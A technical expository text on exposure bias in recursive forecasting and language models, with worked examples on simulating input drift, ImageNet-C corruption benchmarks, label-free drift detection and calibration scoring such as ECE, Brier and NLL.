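In *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) argue that the usual account of exposure bias as a mismatch of input distributions is incomplete. They argue that when the predictor's input leaves out part of the true state, the training data may not determine what the predictor should do with its own outputs.

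Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_p)$ be a window of the last $p$ values, latest first. A rollout puts the prediction $g(x)$ at the front of the window and drops the oldest value:

$$T_g(x)=(g(x),x_1,\dots,x_{p-1}),\qquad \Phi_g(x)=g(T_g(x)),$$

where $\Phi_g(x)$ is the forecast two steps ahead. Let $M$ be the support of the data, roughly the set of windows that can occur in it, and let $g^\star$ be the predictor with the lowest possible mean squared one-step error. The theorem of Green and colleagues applies if some window $x$ in $M$ leads to a window $z=T_{g^\star}(x)$ outside $M$. There are then two predictors with the same, lowest possible one-step error that give different two-step forecasts from $x$.

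The proof is by construction. Since $z$ lies outside the support, some neighbourhood of $z$ never contains any data. Let one predictor be $g^\star$ itself, and let the other equal $g^\star$ everywhere except in that neighbourhood, where it outputs some other constant. Both fit any amount of one-step data equally well, but the rollout from $x$ goes straight to $z$, where they disagree.

A trained network still gives an output at $z$, which is determined by its architecture and training procedure and may happen to be good. Taken alone, the theorem describes an extreme covariate shift in which the training data contain none of the relevant inputs. In an example from the same paper, the correct target also changes.

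In this example each value repeats the one from three steps earlier, $y_{t+1}=y_{t-2}$, but the predictor sees only the last two values. Three histories occur:

| $y_t,\;y_{t-1},\;y_{t-2}$ | Window the predictor sees | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

If the histories behind the window (1, 1) are equally common, the best prediction from it is their average, 0. The rollout puts this 0 at the front of the window, which becomes (0, 1). In the recorded data, (0, 1) always precedes −1, so the predictor outputs −1. But the correct value two steps ahead is $y_{t+2}=y_{t-1}=1$ for both histories. The correct target for (0, 1) therefore depends on whether the 0 was recorded or predicted.

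More data would not help, since the predictor is already the best possible one for its task. Adding self-generated windows to the training data would not be enough either. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best output for (0, 1) would be 0, which is always off by 1. $P(y\mid x)$ has changed along with $P(x)$, as it did for the thermometer reading of 8 degrees.

Green and colleagues use the word provenance for information about how an input arose. In the example, a tag that marks each entry as observed or generated is enough to tell the two cases apart, and the error falls to zero. In general, if $Z$ is the window and $P$ its provenance, knowing $P$ lowers the best achievable mean squared error by

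$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,P]\;\big|\;Z\big)\big].$$

This is positive only if windows that look the same have different average targets depending on their provenance.

They then split the error on self-generated windows into parts. Let $R_h(q)$ be the mean squared error of a predictor $q$ on windows from $h$ steps into a rollout, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the class of functions that the chosen kind of network can represent. Let $R_h^\star(Z)$ be the lowest error that any function of the window can reach, and $R_h^\star(Z,P)$ the lowest error with provenance as well. For the teacher-forced predictor $g_{\mathrm{TF}}$,

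$$R_h(g_{\mathrm{TF}})-R_h^\star(Z,P)=\underbrace{R_h(g_{\mathrm{TF}})-\inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}R_h(q)}_{\text{training mismatch}}+\underbrace{\inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}R_h(q)-R_h^\star(Z)}_{\text{limits of the network class}}+\underbrace{R_h^\star(Z)-R_h^\star(Z,P)}_{\text{missing provenance}} .$$

The error in the linear example with the noisy instrument can be split the same way. Changing the slope from 2 to 1.6 removed a training mismatch of 0.20, and the network class added no error because no nonlinear function does better. Knowing a reading's provenance helps there only if clean and noisy readings arrive mixed. With equal numbers of each, the best single slope is about 1.78 and leaves an error variance of 0.69. Tagging the noisy readings would let the predictor use a slope of 1.6 for them and 2 for the clean ones, which would lower the variance to 0.65.

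### Tests on three time series

Green and colleagues tested these ideas on hourly data from an electricity transformer (ETTh1), a simulated chaotic series (Mackey-Glass) and meteorological measurements (Weather). Small networks predicted the next value from the previous 20 values, then ran for 20 steps on their own outputs.

Green and colleagues used a linear probe, a logistic regression, to distinguish observed windows from self-generated ones. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of rollout steps, strongly on ETTh1, moderately on Mackey-Glass and weakly on Weather. This confirms that rollouts move away from the training data, but ordinary covariate shift would have the same effect, so they treat the probe as a diagnostic and not as proof of their theory.

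Green and colleagues next saved the self-generated windows and trained new networks to predict the true next value from them. These networks often matched or beat the original on Mackey-Glass and Weather, but did much worse on ETTh1. They take this as evidence that self-generated windows pose a different prediction problem. The worse results on ETTh1 may also reflect ordinary training difficulties, since by definition the best network of the same kind cannot do worse than the original on these windows. The 4,000 training steps may have been too few, or the test period may have differed from the training period.

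Giving the new networks provenance tags, which marked the generated entries in each window, made little difference. At a given rollout step, the same entries are generated in every window, so a network trained for only that step could not have learned anything from the tags.

The last test used scheduled sampling in the original training, mixing the network's own predictions into its training inputs. The table gives rollout error relative to teacher forcing, so values below 1 are improvements. The ± figures show variation between runs.

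| Series | Part of rollout | Scheduled sampling | With provenance tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | early | 1.040 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.080 |
| ETTh1 | middle | 1.071 ± 0.011 | 0.905 ± 0.122 |
| ETTh1 | late | 1.059 ± 0.013 | 0.957 ± 0.130 |
| Mackey-Glass | early | 0.972 ± 0.006 | 1.036 ± 0.017 |
| Mackey-Glass | middle | 0.925 ± 0.016 | 0.979 ± 0.032 |
| Mackey-Glass | late | 0.887 ± 0.025 | 0.870 ± 0.049 |
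| Weather | early | 1.002 ± 0.062 | 1.580 ± 0.541 |
| Weather | middle | 0.990 ± 0.091 | 0.979 ± 0.327 |
| Weather | late | 0.981 ± 0.110 | 0.999 ± 0.312 |

On ETTh1, the tags turned a small loss into a gain, but only the early gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Mackey-Glass, plain scheduled sampling did better until late in the rollout, and on Weather the tags mainly made the results erratic. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts an advantage only where provenance carries information about the target and the network uses it. None of the real series isolates the conflict between opposite targets shown in the (0, 1) example.

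All three kinds of network often predicted the next value more accurately from windows that the tagged network had generated. Better training had improved the inputs as well as the response to them. This effect on the inputs separates rollouts from ordinary supervised learning, and a test on a fixed set of degraded inputs cannot detect it.

### Do text models recover from their own errors?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to its input. Its basic training uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a human text from the actual tokens before it. Many researchers therefore expected errors to accumulate as generated text became longer.

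In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found little sign of this. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text as an opening, and scored the 20 words it wrote next. Starting from real text improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most. Human raters saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the opening. The gap did not clearly widen in any of these comparisons as the opening grew from 20 to 60 words.

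He and colleagues also trained a small model on text from a larger one, so that the larger model's next-word probabilities were the correct ones after any opening. The small model's deviation from these probabilities was at most about 3% larger after its own text than after the larger model's. Shuffling the words of the opening raised the deviation by almost 90%, so the measure can detect a severe mismatch. That increase shrank as the model continued writing after a shuffled opening, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

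Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They applied the imitation-learning bound to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as the expert. GPT-2 continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512 tokens. Its accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the one-step error but only 0.40 with the average error during generation.

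The error was 61% higher than the one-step error alone would produce when the model always chose the most probable token, 39% higher when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 25% higher with more randomness. Always choosing the most probable token also made the model repeat the same sentence in a loop. The one-step error is the same for all these ways of choosing tokens, so the differences must arise during generation.

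The two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. An excess of 61% makes the total 1.61 times the level without accumulation, whereas the quadratic bound allows several hundred times that level at these lengths. The growth is quadratic, but with a very small coefficient. If the excess grows in proportion to length, 39% over roughly 460 generated tokens corresponds to about 5% over 60, close to the few percent that He and colleagues measured with a different method. They also drew tokens at random, which avoids the worst loops.

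### Errors planted in a model's history

Errors are easy to miss in open-ended text, because many continuations are acceptable and fluent writing can contain false statements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with only one right answer. A model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

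All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the scoring judged each update relative to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

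This decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell in both small and large models as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues the pattern when its history is full of mistakes, and that larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

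Here, earlier errors pass into the recursion's next state and also raise $\varepsilon$, the rate at which new errors arise.

Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible explanation is that the set-up removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough, since Gemma3 models still self-conditioned with such reasoning in their history.

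Keeping only the most recent turns in the input also helped, and Gemma3 12B could continue for longer with shorter windows. This works because the latest total contains everything the next update needs, but it would fail in a task that depends on older details. When instructed to check earlier answers, Gemma3 models improved at first but then used up their input space, while Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors as they checked.

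Self-generated text is not harmful in itself. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers in a single turn without written reasoning, whereas R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add more than 100, with all of its intermediate steps serving as self-generated inputs.

Planted errors are a cleaner test than naturally occurring ones, but the task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step in such a task was wrong often requires judgement.

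Serval (2026) supports parts of this account in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, where Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed records one by one and numbered each answer. In 8,000 undisturbed steps the model made no counting errors. Serval then raised one number in the history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong value. The error neither grew nor shrank, as in the recursion with $L=1$ and no new errors. Because the model still added 1 correctly at each later step, this result shows that errors persist but not that they cause more errors. In another 20 runs, a reminder of the correct value before each message corrected the count within two steps.

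Small models' failure to abandon an unsuccessful action looks closer to self-conditioning. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small language models tend to repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. A second failure of the same call made repeating it about 28 times as probable (an increase of 3.33 nats). Rewording the error message made almost no difference. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed nearly the whole effect, and no model then repeated the exact call when it chose its most probable output. The text of the call mattered far more than the information about its failure, as one would expect if the models were continuing a pattern.

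This later evidence only partly settles the dispute over self-recovery. He and colleagues found that models can return to fluent text after a garbled opening. This is possible because the task requires only plausible text, which is plentiful in the training data. A running total or count, however, has to match one particular history, and the next answer can be just as fluent when the previous one was wrong. To recover, the model must either be given the true value again or recompute it from the original data.

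## How drift is simulated in an evaluation

To test how a predictor performs on degraded inputs, evaluators usually take clean test recordings with known targets and degrade the inputs on purpose. This is faster than waiting for sensors to age. A sound protocol has six steps.

1. Freeze the predictor, including the constants that centre and scale its inputs. If the software recomputes these constants from the degraded inputs, it repairs part of the damage, and the test measures a different predictor.
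2. Choose a degradation that could occur in use, and define it as a function that anyone can rerun.
3. Apply it at graded severities. In the linear example, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the clean predictor an error variance of $0.25+4\sigma^2$, which is 0.29 at $\sigma=0.1$, 0.61 at 0.3 and 1.25 at 0.5. A test at one severity cannot show how fast the error rises.
4. Keep the targets clean. This needs care when the target is a later reading of the same sensor. If the targets in the linear example also had independent noise of variance 0.25, the measured error variance would be 1.50 instead of 1.25.
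5. Run the predictor on the clean versions of the same inputs, and report both errors.
6. Repeat with new random seeds and on independent trajectories.

Evaluators easily overestimate how many independent trajectories they have. Suppose a test uses ten recorded walks of a robot, with 1,000 predictions in each. The mean error of a walk varies between walks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and individual errors scatter independently around their walk's mean with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the overall mean is $\sqrt{0.04/10+1/10{,}000}\approx 0.064$. Treating all 10,000 predictions as independent would give 0.010. More predictions from the same ten walks would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of walks.

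### Noise, offset, scale and lag

Numerical signals degrade in a few standard ways. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, say that pretrained robot controllers often propose noisy, biased or delayed movements in unfamiliar settings. The same faults occur in sensor readings, as does the change of scale that Luijken and colleagues represent by the factor $\theta$.

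The table shows each fault applied to the linear example, at a severity that gives the clean predictor a mean squared error of 1.25. For the lag, the true input is a Gaussian series in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.875, and each reading arrives one step late.

| Fault | Reading | Mean squared error of clean predictor | Coverage of ±0.98 | Lowest error possible from the reading |
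|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $x+u$, with $u$ of variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 62% | 1.05 |
| Offset | $x+0.5$ | 1.25 | 48% | 0.25 |
| Scale | $0.5x$ | 1.25 | 62% | 0.25 |
| Lag | previous value of $x$ | 1.25 | 62% | 1.19 |

The faults damage the clean predictor equally. Refitting removes all the damage from the offset and scale faults but little of the damage from the noise and lag faults. An evaluation that simulates only offsets will therefore make refitting look more useful than it would be against noise.

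The simulation has to match how long each fault lasts. A miscalibrated sensor keeps its offset for days, so drawing a new offset for every reading would simulate noise instead. The severity of a lag depends on how fast the signal changes. When neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.99, a one-step delay raises the mean squared error only from 0.25 to 0.33.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test with graded levels of corruption. It applies 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. This gives 75 test conditions. Three of the corruption types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather (snow,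 frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

usually given as a percentage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, serves as a common yardstick because some corruptions are harder than others. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

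Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities. ResNet-50, a later network, has a corruption error of 80%, so its average error is about $0.80\times 88.6\%=70.9\%$. On clean images, AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong and ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts these clean errors first:

$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 104\%.$$

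ResNet-50 is more accurate than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error rises slightly more when noise is added. Across all 15 corruption types, its mCE is 76.7% and its relative mCE is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

That conclusion depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. AlexNet was already wrong on 43.5% of the clean images, so it had less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise it keeps 20% of its clean accuracy (11.4 of 56.5 points), while ResNet-50 keeps 38% (29.1 of 76.1). The relative score is also unstable when AlexNet's accuracy declines little. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error only from 43.5% to 60.7%. Dividing by this small increase gives the compact network SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229%, while its ordinary corruption error is 134%.

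The mCE gives every corruption type the same weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness more generally as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. An engineer who knows that a camera will often be used in fog but never in frost should give fog more weight and frost none.

### Where ImageNet-C scores stand now

ImageNet-C has become a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruption types are no longer new to models trained on such data. Recent models' scores are levelling off near the top of the scale, and it is unclear whether these models generalise better or were trained on the distortions. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortion types meant to be unfamiliar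 even to these models. It is considerably harder for current models, though the best already match or beat the best human observers.

Developers still use ImageNet-C to compare models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large general-purpose image model, reports that it scored best on ImageNet-C among the models compared. Smaller models still make many errors at the highest severity. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, tested ViT-B/16, a mid-sized network trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy at severity 5 averaged 55.5%, ranging from 32.6% for contrast to 77.6% for brightness. The best method they tested for adapting the network during use raised the average to 66.1%. For comparison, Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores imply that ResNet-50 averaged about 39% over all five severities.

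A version of CLIP with the same architecture averaged 25.7% at severity 5, and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, and this training evidently doesn't protect a model from severe corruption. Part of the gap exists because CLIP had to match images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

At severity 5, some images may be so corrupted that nobody could recognise them. Errors on these images are like the part of the error in the linear example that no predictor can remove. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves this level out because the corruption often hides the object. Its tests use Gaussian and shot noise and are repeated over five seeds.

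### Why some corruptions must stay out of training

A predictor trained on the test corruptions may do well on them without coping any better with new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur was not enough for a network to handle other kinds. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 test types, and to say so clearly if they do. They supply four other types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

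An evaluation should also include more than one type of corruption. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a denoising filter to images before passing them to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise. The filter could have looked like an improvement in a test that used only noise.

How new a held-out corruption type is depends on which types remain in training. Sabour and colleagues added small trainable components to a frozen network and trained them to bring its internal representations of corrupted images closer to those of clean ones. In their main tests, they trained on 14 corruption types and tested on the remaining one. When they held out Gaussian noise, training still included shot noise and impulse noise. This design also requires 15 separately trained versions for one set of results,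 whereas a deployed system usually has only one.

Sabour and colleagues therefore trained a single version on all 15 corruption types and tested it on the four extra ones. The table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet at severity 5. PEA is an existing method that aligns the statistics of internal features while the model is in use.

| Method | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Spatter | Saturation |
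|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.3% | 44.9% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| PEA | 68.4% | 50.4% | 73.9% | 77.9% |
| Trained components, adjusted during use | 71.9% | 56.9% | 70.5% | 74.2% |

The trained components gained 7.6 points on speckle noise and 12.0 on Gaussian blur, which closely resemble some of the training types. They gained only 1.4 points on spatter and 0.8 on saturation, and PEA did better on both. An average over the four types would hide this pattern. Holding out a whole group, such as every kind of noise, is a stricter test than holding out a single type.

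### Three ways to test on self-generated inputs

In a rollout, the predictor generates its own degraded inputs, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a corruption function. The evaluator can measure error under three conditions. Predicting from the true history gives the one-step error, and a free rollout gives the rollout error. In the third condition, fixed self-generated states, the evaluator saves states from earlier rollouts and runs several predictors for one step from each state.

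Suppose the true system follows $F(x)=0.9x+0.1$ and all the recordings stay at its resting point, $x=1$. Predictor A outputs $x+0.005$ and predictor B outputs $0.9x+0.11$. The saved state is 1.2, and the true system would move from there to 1.18.

| Condition | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| True history | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Free rollout, after 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Saved state 1.2, target 1.18 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
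| Saved state 1.2, target 1 (recorded value) | 0.205 | 0.190 |

With true history as input, A looks twice as good as B. In a free rollout, A's errors add up, while B's level off at 0.10 because B has learned that the system returns to its resting point. With the saved state, this difference shows up in a single step.

A free rollout comes closest to actual use, but a predictor can have a larger error either because it produces worse inputs or because it responds worse to the same inputs. Scoring every predictor on the same saved states separates these causes, but the result then depends on which predictor generated the states. Green and colleagues found that windows generated by a better-trained network can be easier for other networks too. It is therefore safer to save states from every predictor in the comparison and score each predictor on all of them.

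The score also depends on the target. If the evaluator can restart the true system from a saved state, the target is what the system does next from that state, and the score measures how well the predictor has learned the system's behaviour. If the evaluator has only recordings, the target is the next recorded value, so the predictor has to correct the earlier error as well as predict the next step. In the example, most of the error against the recorded value comes from the saved state, so the gap between A and B looks small in comparison.

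### The exposure-bias ratio

*MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effect of self-generated inputs on diffusion language models in one number. These models start from a fully masked response and fill in its words over many steps. Standard training masks part of a true response and trains the model to restore it, so all the visible words are correct. In use, the visible words of the response are the model's own earlier choices.

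Let $x_0$ be the true response, $x_t$ the same response with a share $t$ of its words masked, and $\hat{x}_t$ the model's own partial response at the same stage. The exposure-bias ratio is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{EB}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid \hat{x}_t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_t)\big]},$$

the loss on self-generated context divided by the loss on true context. A ratio of 1 means that the model's own words do no harm.

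With standard training, the ratio rose steeply during generation, and by the end the loss was substantially higher on self-generated context than on true context. With MemDLM, Pei and colleagues' training method, the ratio rose much less steeply. MemDLM simulates two filling-in steps during training and stores what it learns from them in a small set of temporary weights. The ratio still rose less steeply than with standard training when the model ran without these weights, so the simulation had improved the model itself. The method roughly doubles the training time.

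The ratio probably overstates the harm from wrong words. The model fills in the words it is most confident about first, so the words still masked tend to be the difficult ones, whereas the true-context condition masks positions at random. The ratio could therefore exceed 1 even if every word the model had chosen were correct. Masking the same positions in the true response would remove this difference. The model may also have begun a different but equally good response, in which case the recorded words are no longer the right continuation, but the loss still counts departures from them as errors.

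A ratio also doesn't show how large the losses are. A model whose loss rises from 0.5 to 1.0 has a ratio of 2.0, while one whose loss rises from 1.0 to 1.6 has a ratio of only 1.6, even though its loss is higher in both conditions. Evaluators should report both losses along with the ratio.

### Measuring drift without labels

In deployment, the correct targets often arrive late or never, but engineers can still compare the inputs with those from training. One method is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployed ones and measure its accuracy on inputs it has not seen. The linear probe of Green and colleagues works this way. With equal numbers of training and deployed inputs, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier has found no difference, and the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

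Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ for single numbers. With $x,x'$ drawn independently from the training inputs and $w,w'$ from the deployed ones,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(w,w')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,w)].$$

This quantity is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as inputs become more similar to others in their own set than to those in the other set.

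Neither method measures damage to the predictions. The table compares three changes in the linear example. In the second, the instrument stays exact but the true inputs average 3 instead of 0. In the third, the instrument shrinks its readings and adds noise.

| Change in use | Best classifier accuracy | MMD² | Error variance of the clean predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 0.25 | 52.7% | 0.0025 | 1.25 |
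| True inputs average 3 | 93.3% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Reading is $0.8x$ plus noise of variance 0.36 | 50% | 0 | 1.85 |

The largest measured drift does no harm because the linear relation still holds at the new inputs. The most damaging change leaves the distribution of readings the same, so a test on individual readings cannot detect it. A test on sequences of readings might, because noise makes neighbouring readings less alike. Even for the first change, the classifier would need about 1,400 test inputs for its accuracy to be two standard errors above chance.

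Comparing two sets of images directly works poorly because images have so many dimensions. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of reducing inputs to fewer numbers before testing for a difference. Across the shifts they tried, the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. Classifiers trained to tell the two sets apart were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

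Later work sought measures that track the error more closely. Sabour and colleagues fed clean and corrupted copies of the same images to a frozen ViT-B/16 and measured how far the internal representations moved, relative to their size. Across the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, the correlation between this distance and the error was 0.78. Part of that correlation arises because both increase with severity. Subtracting the average at each severity reduced it to 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.77. They computed the interval by resampling whole corruption types, because the five severities of one type are not independent. The measure needs no labels, but it does need a clean copy of every image, so it can be used in a simulation but not on images from a deployed camera.

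Sun and colleagues test single cases instead of whole distributions. They train a generative model on expert robot movements and use it to score how unusual a proposed movement is. If $s$ is that score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of expert movements kept out of training, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 reference movements, a score above all of theirs gives $p=0.01$. The system corrects a movement only if $p$ falls below a chosen threshold.

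Ordinary robot runs have no record of which movements were wrong, so Sun and colleagues inserted known disturbances and checked whether the score flagged them. They note that these disturbances are not always harmful. A detector can therefore miss some of them without harming the task.

### Does simulated drift resemble real drift?

Robustness to synthetic corruption is a poor guide to robustness to some natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in their 2020 paper *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. *DINOv3* reports that its model did best on ImageNet-C, but that a competitor, PE, was slightly ahead on two collections of deliberately difficult photographs. These photographs are difficult for reasons other than image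 quality, so artificial blur may still predict the effect of real blur. Evaluators can test this by collecting a small labelled sample of naturally degraded inputs and checking whether the predictors rank in the same order on it as in the simulation.

Independent noise is an especially poor substitute for a model's own errors, which tend to persist from step to step. Suppose a predictor averages its last 32 readings, each with a noise variance of 0.25. If the noise is independent, it adds only 0.008 to the variance of the average. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the added variance is 0.106, about 14 times as much. A test with independent noise would therefore make this predictor seem almost unaffected by its own errors.

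A better simulation records the errors from real rollouts and adds whole sequences of them to clean histories, which preserves their bias and their correlation over time. But the errors are then separated from the states in which they arose, so this simulation cannot replace a free rollout.

Evaluators should also report trivial baselines, such as repeating the last value. For a signal with variance 1 and a correlation of $0.99^h$ between values $h$ steps apart, this baseline has a one-step mean squared error of 0.02. A predictor with the same error accounts for 98% of the variance but is no more accurate than the baseline. The baseline's error at $h$ steps is $2(1-0.99^h)$. From 69 steps on, this exceeds 1, the error of always predicting the mean, so long rollouts need the mean as a second baseline.

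When a sensor becomes noisy, holding its last clean value can even give a lower error than using the new readings. Suppose the input in the linear example is this signal, and its readings suddenly acquire noise of variance 0.25. The clean predictor's mean squared error is 1.25 if it uses the noisy readings. If it keeps using the last clean reading, the error after $k$ steps is $0.25+8(1-0.99^k)$, which stays below 1.25 for 13 steps.

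## How the reliability of uncertainty is scored under drift

Most scores in a drift evaluation measure how wrong the predictions are. If the predictor also outputs an uncertainty, evaluators need to check separately whether that uncertainty rises with the errors. They need more than one score for this, because a useless predictor can score perfectly on several of the usual ones.

### Scores for classifiers

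A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 70% are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 55% are right. The ECE is $0.6\times 0.2+0.4\times 0.05=0.14$. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests geospatial models, also reports mean confidence minus mean accuracy. In this example, the difference is $0.78-0.64=+0.14$, which indicates overconfidence. ECE can be much larger under severe drift. *Expectation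 Consistency Loss* (2026) reports values above 55% for uncorrected classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches.

The ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If the 40 less confident predictions were right 90% of the time, the ECE would be 0.24 with separate bins but 0 with a single bin for all 100 predictions, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel. Small samples also inflate the score. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier with these confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 predictions, since the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If a test has fewer images at the highest severity, calibration can therefore appear to worsen there even if it hasn't. Some newer estimators don't use bins, but *V-ECE* (2026) points out that they require a choice of bandwidth instead.

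The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins. Let $c$ be the confidence, and let $o$ be 1 if the chosen class is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of $(c-o)^2$, and the NLL is the average of $-\log c$ for right predictions and $-\log(1-c)$ for wrong ones. With more than two classes, evaluators usually compute the Brier score from the probabilities of all the classes and the NLL from the probability of the true class. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The ECE is not proper. A classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*).

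The table applies the three scores to the same 100 predictions with different confidences attached.

| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.736 |
| 0.64 for both | 0 | 0.230 | 0.653 |
| 0.7 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |

The ECE doesn't distinguish the last two rows, although only the last one separates more reliable predictions from less reliable ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tests language models as judges, therefore uses the Brier score and NLL as its main measures and the ECE as a secondary one.

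The Brier score also rises when accuracy falls, even if the confidence remains correct. To isolate calibration, evaluators can split it into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the original confidences this is

$$0.2304-0.0054+0.0250=0.2500 .$$

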